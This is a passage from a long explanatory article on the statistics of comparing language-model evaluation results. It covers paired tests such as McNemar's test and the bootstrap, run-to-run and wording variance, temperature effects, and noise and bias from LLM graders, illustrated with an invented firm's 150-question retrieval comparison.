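Here (b + c)/n is 0.22 and the squared gap is only 0.0036, so the precision depends almost entirely on the number of discordant questions. If B alone had been right on 10 questions and A alone on 1, the scores would still have been 99 and 90, but the standard error would have been 2.2 points and the interval +1.8 to +10.2, which excludes zero. The two accuracies alone therefore don't show whether a gap is larger than chance would explain.

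In the firm's case, pairing helps about as much as having 2.1 times as many questions, which is a typical gain. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons among five small open models on four public benchmarks and found that an unpaired analysis would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the gap needed for significance from 11 points to 8. He expects pairing to help more when the two systems are very similar, as two retrieval pipelines that use the same language model should be.

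### McNemar's test

McNemar's test works out how easily chance alone could produce the split of 21 to 12. Suppose A and B are equally accurate over all the questions the firm might ask. Then a discordant question is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test has four steps:

1. Set aside the 117 questions on which the methods agree, since they favour neither.
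2. Treat the 33 discordant questions as 33 tosses. On average, 16.5 would favour B.
3. Add up the probabilities of 21, 22 and so on up to 33 tosses favouring B. The total is 8.1%.
4. Double it, because a split of 21 to 12 in A's favour would have been just as surprising. The result is the p-value, about 0.16.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. With 33 discordant questions, B would have needed 23 of them.

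In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods attempt the same 20 tasks. The new method alone succeeds on 8, and the old one alone succeeds on 1. If the methods were equally good, each of these nine tasks would be equally likely to favor either method, like a fair coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 equally likely outcomes, of which 10 have at least 8 heads. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in favor of the old method gives 20/512, or p = 0.04. Even a 35-point difference in accuracy therefore only just reaches significance on these 20 tasks.

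Accuracy gaps that look large are often not statistically significant. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how well automatic measures judge the novelty of mathematical proofs, the best language model was right and the proposed measure wrong on 15 of 76 items, while the reverse was true on 8. The gap is 9 points (p = 0.21). *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a gap of 14.3 points between two models on German questions (p = 0.39). Those figures are consistent with a test set of only 28 questions, in which only one model was right on 8 questions and only the other on 4.

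The exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six discordant questions. If there are five and all of them favour B, p is 2/32, or 0.06.

The exact test is also somewhat too cautious, because its p-values move in jumps. With 33 discordant questions, a split of 22 to 11 gives 0.08 and the next possible split, 23 to 10, gives 0.035. So two equally good methods would produce a "significant" result only 3.5% of the time, not 5%. The mid-p version reduces this problem by counting only half the probability of the split that occurred, which lowers the firm's p-value to 0.12. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend mid-p over the exact test, and so does Arawjo for small AI evaluations. The difference is modest. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, the mid-p test detected a real gap 79% of the time and the exact test 76%.

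Many papers use an approximation instead. They square the difference between the two counts and divide by the sum of the counts, which here gives 9²/33 = 2.45 and p = 0.12. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which brings the firm's p-value back to 0.16. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluations, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 10 discordant questions and the approximation otherwise.

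### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling. A computer draws 150 questions at random from the firm's 150, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It scores both methods on this list and records the gap between them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Both methods must use the same list each time, because separate lists would bring back the noise that pairing removes. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) follows this rule, applying each of its 1,000 resampled lists to every method it compares.

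For the firm, the bootstrap gives an interval of about −1.3 to +13.3, almost the same as the one from the paired standard error. Wang explains this by showing that when the gap is small compared with the number of discordant questions, both the bootstrap and McNemar's test reduce to the difference between the two discordant counts divided by the square root of their sum. Here that is 9/√33 = 1.57, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

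The bootstrap also works for measures with no simple formula. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) scored language models and human experts on how well they ranked 30 venture projects. It resampled the projects 10,000 times and recorded the difference in ranking quality between each pair of forecasters, because comparing separate confidence intervals can mislead when they all rank the same projects.

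However, bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few discordant questions. Suppose B alone is right on 5 of 150 questions and A alone on none. A cannot score higher than B in any resampled list, and only 0.6% of the lists leave out all five questions and give a gap of zero. The bootstrap interval therefore excludes zero, although the exact test gives p = 0.06. Arawjo found that none of the bootstrap intervals he tried for paired right-or-wrong data reached 95% coverage even with 100 questions, and he advises against using them with fewer. In Kotawala's simulations, the problem had largely disappeared by 500 questions.

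### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that B is better, which is probably what the firm most wants to know. Bowyer and colleagues start from a prior in which all true accuracies are equally likely and the correlation between the methods is probably positive. They then draw 10,000 random combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weight them using the two-by-two table as the data, the same method they use in their model for clusters.

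In their simulations, this Bayesian interval had close to the right coverage on small sets, while the usual paired interval and the bootstrap were too narrow. However, as in their single-score simulations, the simulated data matched the prior. Arawjo tested the Bayesian interval on a wider range of simulated and real results and preferred the Bonett-Price interval, which adds 1 to each discordant count and 2 to the number of questions before applying the paired formula. The Bonett-Price interval had better coverage in the worst cases. The Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 questions, probably because few of its 10,000 random combinations fit the data when there are many questions. Drawing more combinations should help.

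A simpler Bayesian version can find the probability that B is better without random draws. Before seeing the results, it treats every possible division of the questions among the four cells of the table as equally likely. For the firm, it gives a 94% probability that B is better than A and about a 77% probability that B is better by more than 3 points. The 94% is consistent with the p-value of 0.16, which counts splits in both directions and includes the full probability of the observed split. The 6% probability that A is better is half the mid-p value of 0.12.

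| Method | Result for the invented example |
|---|---|
| Unpaired standard error | −4.9 to +16.9 points |
| Paired standard error | −1.4 to +13.4 |
| Paired bootstrap | −1.3 to +13.3 |
| Bonett-Price | −1.6 to +13.5 |
| Bayesian, four cells | −1.6 to +13.3; 94% probability that B is better |
| McNemar, exact | p = 0.16 |
| McNemar, mid-p | p = 0.12 |

The choice among the paired methods hardly matters here. It matters more when a result is close to the significance threshold, or when there are only a handful of discordant questions, in which case McNemar's mid-p test and the Bonett-Price interval are the safest choices. Kotawala compared four tests on seven pairs of models with accuracy gaps of at most 2 points. The tests disagreed on only one pair, which had a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate McNemar test gave p = 0.049 for that pair and the exact test gave p = 0.054,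 a difference too small to base a decision on.

### Partial credit and clusters

McNemar's test cannot use partial credit. If a rubric gives B 0.8 and A 0.5 on a question, the difference is +0.3, and the paired standard error is the standard deviation of these differences across all n questions, divided by √n. With several hundred questions, this or the paired bootstrap works well. For smaller sets, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, adds up the ranks of those that favour B, and compares the total with the totals that would arise if each difference were equally likely to favour either method.

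All these tests assume the grades are correct, which is doubtful if a language model assigned them. A grader biased towards longer answers will score the method that produces them too highly, and extra questions will only make the false result look more certain. Arawjo found that for 1-to-5 ratings, the risk of a false positive was often highest when the grader's agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers usually describe as "almost perfect". He suggests having people grade a random subset, estimating the grader's bias from it, and correcting the comparison.

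The tests also assume independent questions. If several questions share a source, Miller's clustered standard error can be applied to the difference between the methods on each question, just as it is applied to one method's scores. Clustering often matters less for a gap than for a single score, because a filing that is hard for both methods lowers both scores equally. It matters a great deal if one method's advantage comes from particular sources. Kotawala compared models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. Grouping by subject typically multiplied the variance of the gap by less than 2, but it multiplied the variance by 31.5 for the fourth and fifth models, whose 6.6-point gap came mainly from a few subjects.

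In the firm's case, a reranker might help only with long annual reports. If so, the 21 questions that B alone got right might come from a few documents, and the true p-value would be higher than 0.16. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares models of Yiddish, applies McNemar's test to individual words. Words in the same sentence are unlikely to be independent, so its p-values may be too low.

### What a non-significant gap means

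The firm's result is not significant, but this does not show that A and B are equally good. The interval from −1.4 to +13.4 points includes a slight loss from the reranker, no effect, and a gain large enough to justify almost any cost. The best single estimate is still a gain of 6 points. The p-value of 0.16 is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 12 if the methods were equal, not the probability that they are equal.

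*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that run ticket-hall information kiosks, shows how the same gap can change status as questions are added. Fine-tuning a small model raised its score by 1.97 points on 238 held-out cases, with a paired bootstrap interval from −0.17 to +4.16. On all 955 cases the gain was 1.72 points, with an interval from +0.72 to +2.74. The estimate barely moved, but only the second result was significant. (The larger set includes 717 cases that were not held out, so it is less clean as a test.)

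To show that two methods are practically equal, one needs a narrow interval around zero. On the same 955 cases, the fine-tuned model differed from GPT-5.4, a much larger model, by 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.93 to +0.94. A true difference of more than about 1 point is therefore unlikely. If the firm regarded any gain under 3 points as worthless, it could reject the reranker only if the whole interval lay below +3, which its 150 questions are far too few to achieve. (How many it would need is a separate calculation.)

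The firm still has to choose a method, and a significance test measures the strength of the evidence but not the costs and benefits of each option. If the reranker cost nothing, B would be the better choice, because it is more likely to help than to hurt. If the reranker is expensive, the firm could write more test questions before paying for it.

### When a paper publishes only totals

Arawjo notes that just 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Many papers give only each method's accuracy, so readers cannot tell how many questions were discordant (answered correctly by one method but not the other), though they can still work out some limits on that number.

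If A answers 90 of 150 questions correctly and B answers 99, the number of discordant questions, which only one method answers correctly, can be anywhere from 9 (all favouring B) to 111. The standard error of the gap could therefore be anywhere from 1.9 to 7.0 points. Kotawala gives the equivalent limits for the correlation between the two methods' scores, here −0.59 and 0.88. If the correlation is between 0.3 and 0.7, as it was for the leading models that Anthropic compared, the standard error is between 4.7 points (at 0.3) and 3.0 points (at 0.7).

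For a quick estimate, Wang suggests using the standard error of a single score as the standard error of the gap. For method A that is 4.0 points, close to the true 3.8. This works when two methods have similar accuracy and a correlation near 0.5, which was typical of the many model pairs he examined. It is less reliable for multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because lucky guesses are independent and make the gap noisier. When only totals are available, Bowyer and colleagues treat the two scores as independent, which is usually more cautious.

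The totals alone can sometimes rule out significance. A gap of five questions or fewer is never significant by the exact test, because p would be at least 0.06 even if every discordant question favoured the same method. On a set of 100 questions, this means any gap of up to 5 percentage points. For a gap of nine questions on a set of 150, p falls below 0.05 only with 17 or fewer discordant questions, which requires a correlation of about 0.76 or more. Two pipelines with the same search step and language model might be that correlated, but two unrelated models probably would not.

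Authors could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the two discordant counts. For example, "B alone 21, A alone 12" is enough to calculate the paired standard error and McNemar's test. Publishing whether each method got each question right is even better, because readers can then account for clusters and compare a new method with the old ones without running the old ones again. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* comes with such scores for all 19 of its models, and Wang could compare more than 100,000 pairs of models only because other teams had shared theirs. Authors can release these scores even when a benchmark's questions are secret, because a paired test needs only a question number and a 0 or 1 for each method.

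## Variation between runs and between questions

A file of ones and zeros records a single run. If the firm put the same 150 questions to method A again, some answers would switch between right and wrong, so the score would probably change even with the same questions, documents and model. This is run-to-run variance, and it occurs in legal work too. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) distilled 500 questions from real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named the other party when given the identical question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

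### Why a second run gives a different score

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values make the most likely tokens even more likely. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

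Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, sampled repeated answers at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers by the small model Qwen-3 8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time. On a small test set, a few such changes are enough to move the score. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) ran 28 particle physics tasks five times on each of ten models. The standard deviation between a model's runs averaged 0.94 tasks passed, or 3.4 percentage points, and the largest difference between a model's best and worst runs was three tasks.

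Longer outputs leave more room for variation. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model twice listed the legal issues in 50 court judgments. The issues overlapped by 78.3% between runs, measured by F1 (100% for identical lists), and the legal citations overlapped by 73.2%. The model's overlap with human experts was about the same, so much of the apparent disagreement between them may be random variation in the model's output.

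Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but not all of the variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1 gives about 1.008. Starting with 1 and adding the two small numbers one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small on its own to change the rounded total.

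Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which reports an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the computation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request lands in. The resulting errors are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a single different token can change the rest of the answer. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" was more likely than "have" on one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%) and slightly less likely on another (46.64% to 46.65%).

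Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size to see how much scores changed. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, which has only 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. Models that answer without a long chain of reasoning varied less, by under 2 points on AIME'24. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation, but customers of a hosted model usually can't choose this. When Faghih and colleagues repeated greedy runs, between 0.2% and 4.9% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

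A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 models. Of these changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be more stable. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same prediction task for 18 months, and one model's error shifted sharply within a day in November 2024 after a change at OpenAI. Repeating a test five times in one afternoon won't reveal such changes. If the firm tests method A in March and method B in June, a change in the model could account for the whole difference in accuracy, so the firm should test both methods in the same period, alternating between them.

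### Other wordings of the same question

Reruns usually keep the wording fixed, but staff will phrase the same request in many ways. Faghih and colleagues had four models answer up to seven equivalent wordings of each question. With greedy decoding, answers to two wordings of a question differed in correctness up to 16.4% of the time, much more often than repeated answers to the same wording did.

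In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed prompts without altering their meaning and measured how far accuracy fell. Averaged over six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, but only 0.4 points to the most harmful paraphrase. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing. Many answers can change even when the average loss is small, because a paraphrase turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of each model's variance to wording, but they ran each prompt only once, so these shares include run-to-run variance and are upper bounds.

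The same confusion can arise when researchers compare two prompts on one output each. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repetitions of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many there were. Repetition with the same model and prompt explained 11% and 34%. A single output from each of two prompts would therefore say very little about which prompt produces more ideas. (Software that optimises prompts automatically adds further variation, because two runs of it can end with different prompts.)

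### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance shows how much of a score's uncertainty comes from reruns and how much from the choice of questions. Give each question a success rate, the chance that the method answers it correctly on any one run. Then

total variance = variance of the per-question success rates + average variance within questions

The first term measures how much success rates differ between questions, which causes question-sampling noise. The second measures the variance within questions, which causes results to vary between runs. For a question with success rate x, this variance is x(1 − x), which is zero if the method is always right or always wrong and highest, at 0.25, when x is 0.5.

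Suppose method A always answers 60 of the firm's 150 questions correctly, always fails on 30, and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 60 correctly. On average it gets 60 + 30 = 90 right, or 60%.

| Questions | Success rate | Squared distance from 0.6 | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Average over all 150 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

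The total is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, which equals the 0.6 × 0.4 in the formula for the standard error of a single score. That standard error, 4.0 points, therefore already includes run-to-run variance, and a separate allowance for reruns would count it twice.

When the same 150 questions are reused, only the variance between runs, 0.10, affects the score. One run's score has a standard deviation of √(0.10/150), or 2.6 points, which is about four questions. The scores of two runs of A would differ by nine or more questions, the gap between A and B, about one time in eight. The two runs would also disagree on 30 questions on average, almost as many as the 33 on which A and B disagreed. A firm can check this with one extra run of A, by counting the questions on which the two runs disagree before it compares A with anything else.

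A single run cannot show how much of the variance is between questions and how much is between runs. If A were always right on 90 questions and always wrong on 60, the whole variance of 0.24 would be between questions and none would be between runs. The score and its standard error would be the same as before, but every rerun would give the same result.

### What repeated runs buy

If the firm runs A several times and averages the results for each question, the variance within questions shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, K. The variance between questions stays the same:

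standard error = √( (0.14 + 0.10/K) / 150 )

| Runs | Standard error for new questions (points) | Standard error for these 150 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.1 | 0 |

Five runs lower the standard error for new questions from 4.0 to 3.3 points, and more runs cannot lower it below 3.1. Even so, five runs give the same precision as one run on 225 questions. At Legal Research Bench's rate of four attorney-hours per question, writing the 75 additional questions would take 300 attorney-hours.

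In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained the most, which is about the same as for method A.

Whether to add runs or questions depends on what they cost. For a fixed budget, Zhou gives the most precise number of runs as

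K = √( (variance within questions / variance between questions) × (cost of a new question / cost of one more run of a question) )

If a new question costs 50 times as much as running and grading an existing one again, this comes to about six runs for method A. Precision changes little near six, so three or ten runs would do nearly as well. According to Zhou, the main benefit of repetition is that two or three runs are enough to estimate how much of the variance is between runs and how much is between questions.

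Five runs produce 750 answers, but the five answers to each question form a cluster because they share its difficulty. Treating all 750 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/750), or 1.8 points. This is too small for new questions, where the correct figure is 3.3 points, and too large for these particular questions, where it is 1.2. In Zhou's data, pooled intervals were also about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard could not be reliably distinguished.

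The remedy is to average the scores for each question, then divide the standard deviation of those 150 averages by √150. If the questions also share filings or statutes, the clustered standard error applies to the averages in the same way.

### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to stabilize scores, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. In his example, a model's success rates on a true/false test at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so success rates above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. This eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between them to 1/4.

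The total variance is 1/4 in both cases, so a single run is equally precise at either temperature. At temperature 1, averaging many runs could reduce the variance to 1/12, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points with 150 questions. The standard error at temperature 0 is 4.1 points, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 can also shift the score. If success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, average accuracy rises from 67% to 75%, because three quarters of the questions have a success rate above one half. The variance between questions rises about fivefold.

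Wang found the same trade-off in real results. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, question-sampling noise was smaller and run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.2, while the total was about the same. A firm that will use its system at temperature 0 should test it at that temperature, since accuracy could differ at another setting.

For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller suggests a better way to remove run-to-run variance: scoring each question by the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Many models can output this probability. If it is 0.7, the question scores 0.7, whichever letter the software would have drawn. In his first example, this cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as unlimited reruns would. The method does not work for free-text answers or questions that require a chain of reasoning.

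### Run noise in paired comparisons

Repeated runs help most in a paired comparison. Pairing removes the difficulty that both methods share, but each method's run-to-run variance remains, and the two add up:

variance of the gap per question = variance of the difference in success rates + A's variance within questions + B's variance within questions

Suppose the reranker doesn't change the success rate on the 60 questions that A always gets right, raises it from 50% to 60% on another 60, and raises it from 0% to 10% on the 30 that A always fails. On average, this would give exactly the firm's two-by-two table, with 21 questions that only B gets right and 12 that only A gets right. The difference in success rates is 0 on 60 questions and 0.1 on the other 90, so its variance across questions is only 0.0024. The variance within questions is 0.10 for A and 0.114 for B, so almost all the noise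 in the comparison comes from variation between runs.

Running each method five times instead of once reduces the standard error of the gap from 3.8 points to 1.7 without adding any questions. If the average gap stayed at 6 points, its interval would be about +2.6 to +9.4, which excludes zero.

This is a favourable case, because the reranker never makes a question harder. At the other extreme, each method might give the same answers on every run. The 33 discordant questions would then reflect lasting differences between the methods, and the standard error would stay at 3.8 however many times the runs were repeated. A single run produces the same table in both cases.

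Wang measured which case is more typical. He calculated the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark, a method he calls all-pairs comparison. Where models had answered each question several times, he also split the variance into a part from the questions and a part from the runs. He then plotted the standard errors against accuracy, leaving out pairs in which one model was clearly better.

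On most benchmarks, the total noise in a comparison depended almost entirely on accuracy. For a model with accuracy p, the per-question variance of the gap was close to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of one model's score on a single question. The standard error of one model's accuracy therefore usually works as a quick estimate of the standard error of the gap.

He explains the pattern with a model in which success rates follow a U-shaped distribution called Beta(p, 1 − p), so that most questions are either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The average variance within questions is then p(1 − p)/2. If two models have the same success rate on each question, the gap between them varies only through their runs. Each model contributes p(1 − p)/2 to the variance of that gap, for a total of p(1 − p). Models that do little better than guessing are an exception. Two systems on SWE-bench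 Verified were also exceptions, because they filtered their answers with a fixed rule instead of drawing new ones.

Wang also found that paired noise from runs is usually larger than that from questions, particularly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from runs. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth in comparisons between versions of one model from different stages of training.

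| Analysis | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Averaging over runs helps as much as pairing results by question, but doing both helps far more because averaging removes most of the run noise and pairing removes most of the question noise.

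Estimates of question noise from a few runs need a correction, because an average over five runs still contains a fifth of the run-to-run variance, which looks like a difference between questions. The correction is to estimate the variance within questions, divide it by the number of runs, and subtract the result from the variance of the question averages. When Wang skipped this step on MATH500 data with five answers per question, his estimates of the paired question noise were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

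The size of these gains depends on the benchmark. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and he did not adjust for clusters. In legal and financial sets, a method may help with some filings and hurt with others, and reruns do not reduce that variation. If both methods run at temperature 0, there may be much less run noise for averaging to reduce.

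Averaging over runs also changes what the comparison measures. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true/false questions and another has a 61% chance. With enough runs, the difference becomes statistically significant, although it is too small to matter in practice. If users can ask each model many times and take the majority answer, both will be right on nearly every question. A firm should test its system the way staff will use it. If staff will see one answer per question, the average over runs is the right measure.

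### Thirty runs of the same systems

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, tested how often a single run would rank systems wrongly. They ran every system 30 times on six tasks covering mathematics, programming, science, general questions and writing sonnets. One part compared 12 models, and the other compared ten strategies for using one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, ranging from asking directly to searching through a tree of partial solutions.

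On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88%. If run scores follow a bell curve, 77% means that the two strategies' true scores differ by only about one standard deviation of a single run's score. Someone who ran each strategy once would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one score higher.

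Potatmitis and colleagues then changed one possible cause of instability at a time. For several strategies, scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more. They suggest that batching on the servers and randomness inside the strategies could be responsible, but they did not test either. Clearer prompts and better extraction of the final answer raised scores without making them more stable. More reasoning effort raised costs without reliably improving scores or stability. Better checks on intermediate steps did help. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, some strategies use the model to judge which partial solutions are promising. Replacing those judgements with a perfect checker raised the average score and reduced the variation between runs.

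They also divided the variance of all the individual results by source. Differences between tasks, systems and questions accounted for most of it, and about a quarter remained (24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models). Once the system and the question are fixed, little can vary except the run, so this remainder is probably mostly variance within questions. Only about 1% came from whole runs being better or worse than others, which is consistent with the assumption in the formulas above that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next.

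ReasonBENCH computes its confidence intervals by resampling runs, not questions. The intervals show how precisely 30 runs measure a system's performance on these questions, and they would have to be wider to cover new questions.

### Standard deviations over seeds

Many papers have the same limitation when they report an average "over five seeds" with a standard deviation. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, so a new seed usually means another run on the same questions. For method A, the standard deviation over seeds would be about 2.6 points. An interval based only on this variation would be about 60% plus or minus 2.3 points for the average of five runs. An interval meant to apply to new questions should be plus or minus 6.4 points.

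The spread over seeds can even be zero. Wang gives the example of two models that always give the same answers to 100 true/false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun produces the same two-question gap. But each score could easily have differed by five on another sample of 100 questions, so the gap is not reliable evidence that the second model is better. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on reruns alone.

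A handful of total scores also gives a poor estimate of run-to-run variance, because five totals may lie close together or far apart by chance. It is much better to calculate the variance of the five answers to each question and average it over the questions. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. Authors who publish results for each question should therefore include every run.

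### When the grader is a language model

When a language model grades the answers, a score can change even if the answers stay the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four models graded the same answers ten times at temperature 0. On the two benchmarks where the models compared a candidate's answer with a fixed reference answer, the chance that two gradings of the same answer disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

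The disagreements are mostly on close calls. When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, 87.5% of the comparisons got the same verdict all ten times. On the remaining 12.5%, two gradings of the same comparison disagreed about 40% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern with Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. About 3% of Jev's verdicts on a set of chemistry answers changed at least once in five passes, and in all of these cases the estimated probability was close to one half.

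| Source | What was repeated | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | ten gradings of the same pairs of answers | 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts differ between two gradings |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | five gradings by Jev | standard deviation of accuracy at most 0.93 points |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) | four gradings of 200 proofs by each of three models | standard deviation of agreement with the reference grades 1.1 to 2.4 points |
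| *MÖVE* (2026) | ten gradings of 200 answers per task | 95% intervals 0.9 to 2.1 points wide |

In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, these intervals are about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, the grader that varied most was an open model hosted by ten providers, and the one that varied least ran almost entirely at a single provider. With only three graders, the paper could not separate the effect of the provider from ordinary sampling.

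Random grading noise affects a ranking less than a reader might expect from these figures. Ayyagari's Arena-Hard leaderboard has ten models, and so nine pairs of neighbours. With Gemini as the grader, question-sampling noise alone left six of the nine pairs statistically indistinguishable, and grading noise alone left three. Both together still left six, because grading noise mostly affected pairs that question-sampling noise had already made indistinguishable. Both kinds of noise shrink as the number of questions grows, so grading noise probably has a similarly minor effect on rankings from smaller sets.

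However, random grading errors do not cancel out completely. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on 5% of all answers, right and wrong alike, method A's expected score falls from 60% to 59% and B's from 66% to 64.4%, so the gap shrinks from 6 points to 5.4. A majority vote over several gradings would nearly eliminate this shrinkage if every answer carried the same 5% risk. It helps less when the errors are concentrated on close calls, where five votes may well split three to two.

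### Errors that repetition does not fix

Verdicts can vary more between graders than between repeated runs of the same grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts by the same grader agreed 86% of the time, compared with 76% for verdicts by different graders. Ayyagari checked 15 expected rankings of one model above another. Twelve held in all ten gradings by Gemini, but only eight held for every grader.

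Adding more questions does not remove a grader's bias either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the choice of grader and grading prompt, contain the true value less often as the sample grows.

*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a pipeline of five cooperating model agents with plain retrieval on 100 expert-reviewed questions about Korean policy reports, generating each set of answers three times. The pipeline led on correctness by 0.060 when the grader saw a record of the pipeline's work as well as the answers, but trailed by 0.010 when the grader saw only the answers. With a different model writing the answers, it trailed plain retrieval by 0.118. The pipeline's lead in completeness was more robust, at 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 2 under answer-only grading,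 with an interval from 0.115 to 0.344.

Repeating a test does not correct errors in its answer key. Suppose six of the firm's 150 reference answers are wrong. A method that answers those six questions correctly loses 4 points on every run, and five runs only make the false score look more precise. These errors can also distort the gap between methods. If an analyst took those six answers from a filing that the company later corrected, and B's reranker is better at finding the corrected version, B loses points for giving correct answers.

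Repeated runs can at least help find mistakes in the answer key. If both methods give the same "wrong" answer to a question on all five runs, either the methods share an error or the key is wrong, and an expert can check that question against the source document.

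## The smallest gap a question set can detect

The firm's test found no significant difference, although B got nine more questions right than A. The reranker may do little, or 150 questions may be too few to detect a real gain of 6 percentage points. A team can calculate how likely a question set is to detect a gap of a given size, ideally before writing the questions.

### Power and the minimum detectable gap

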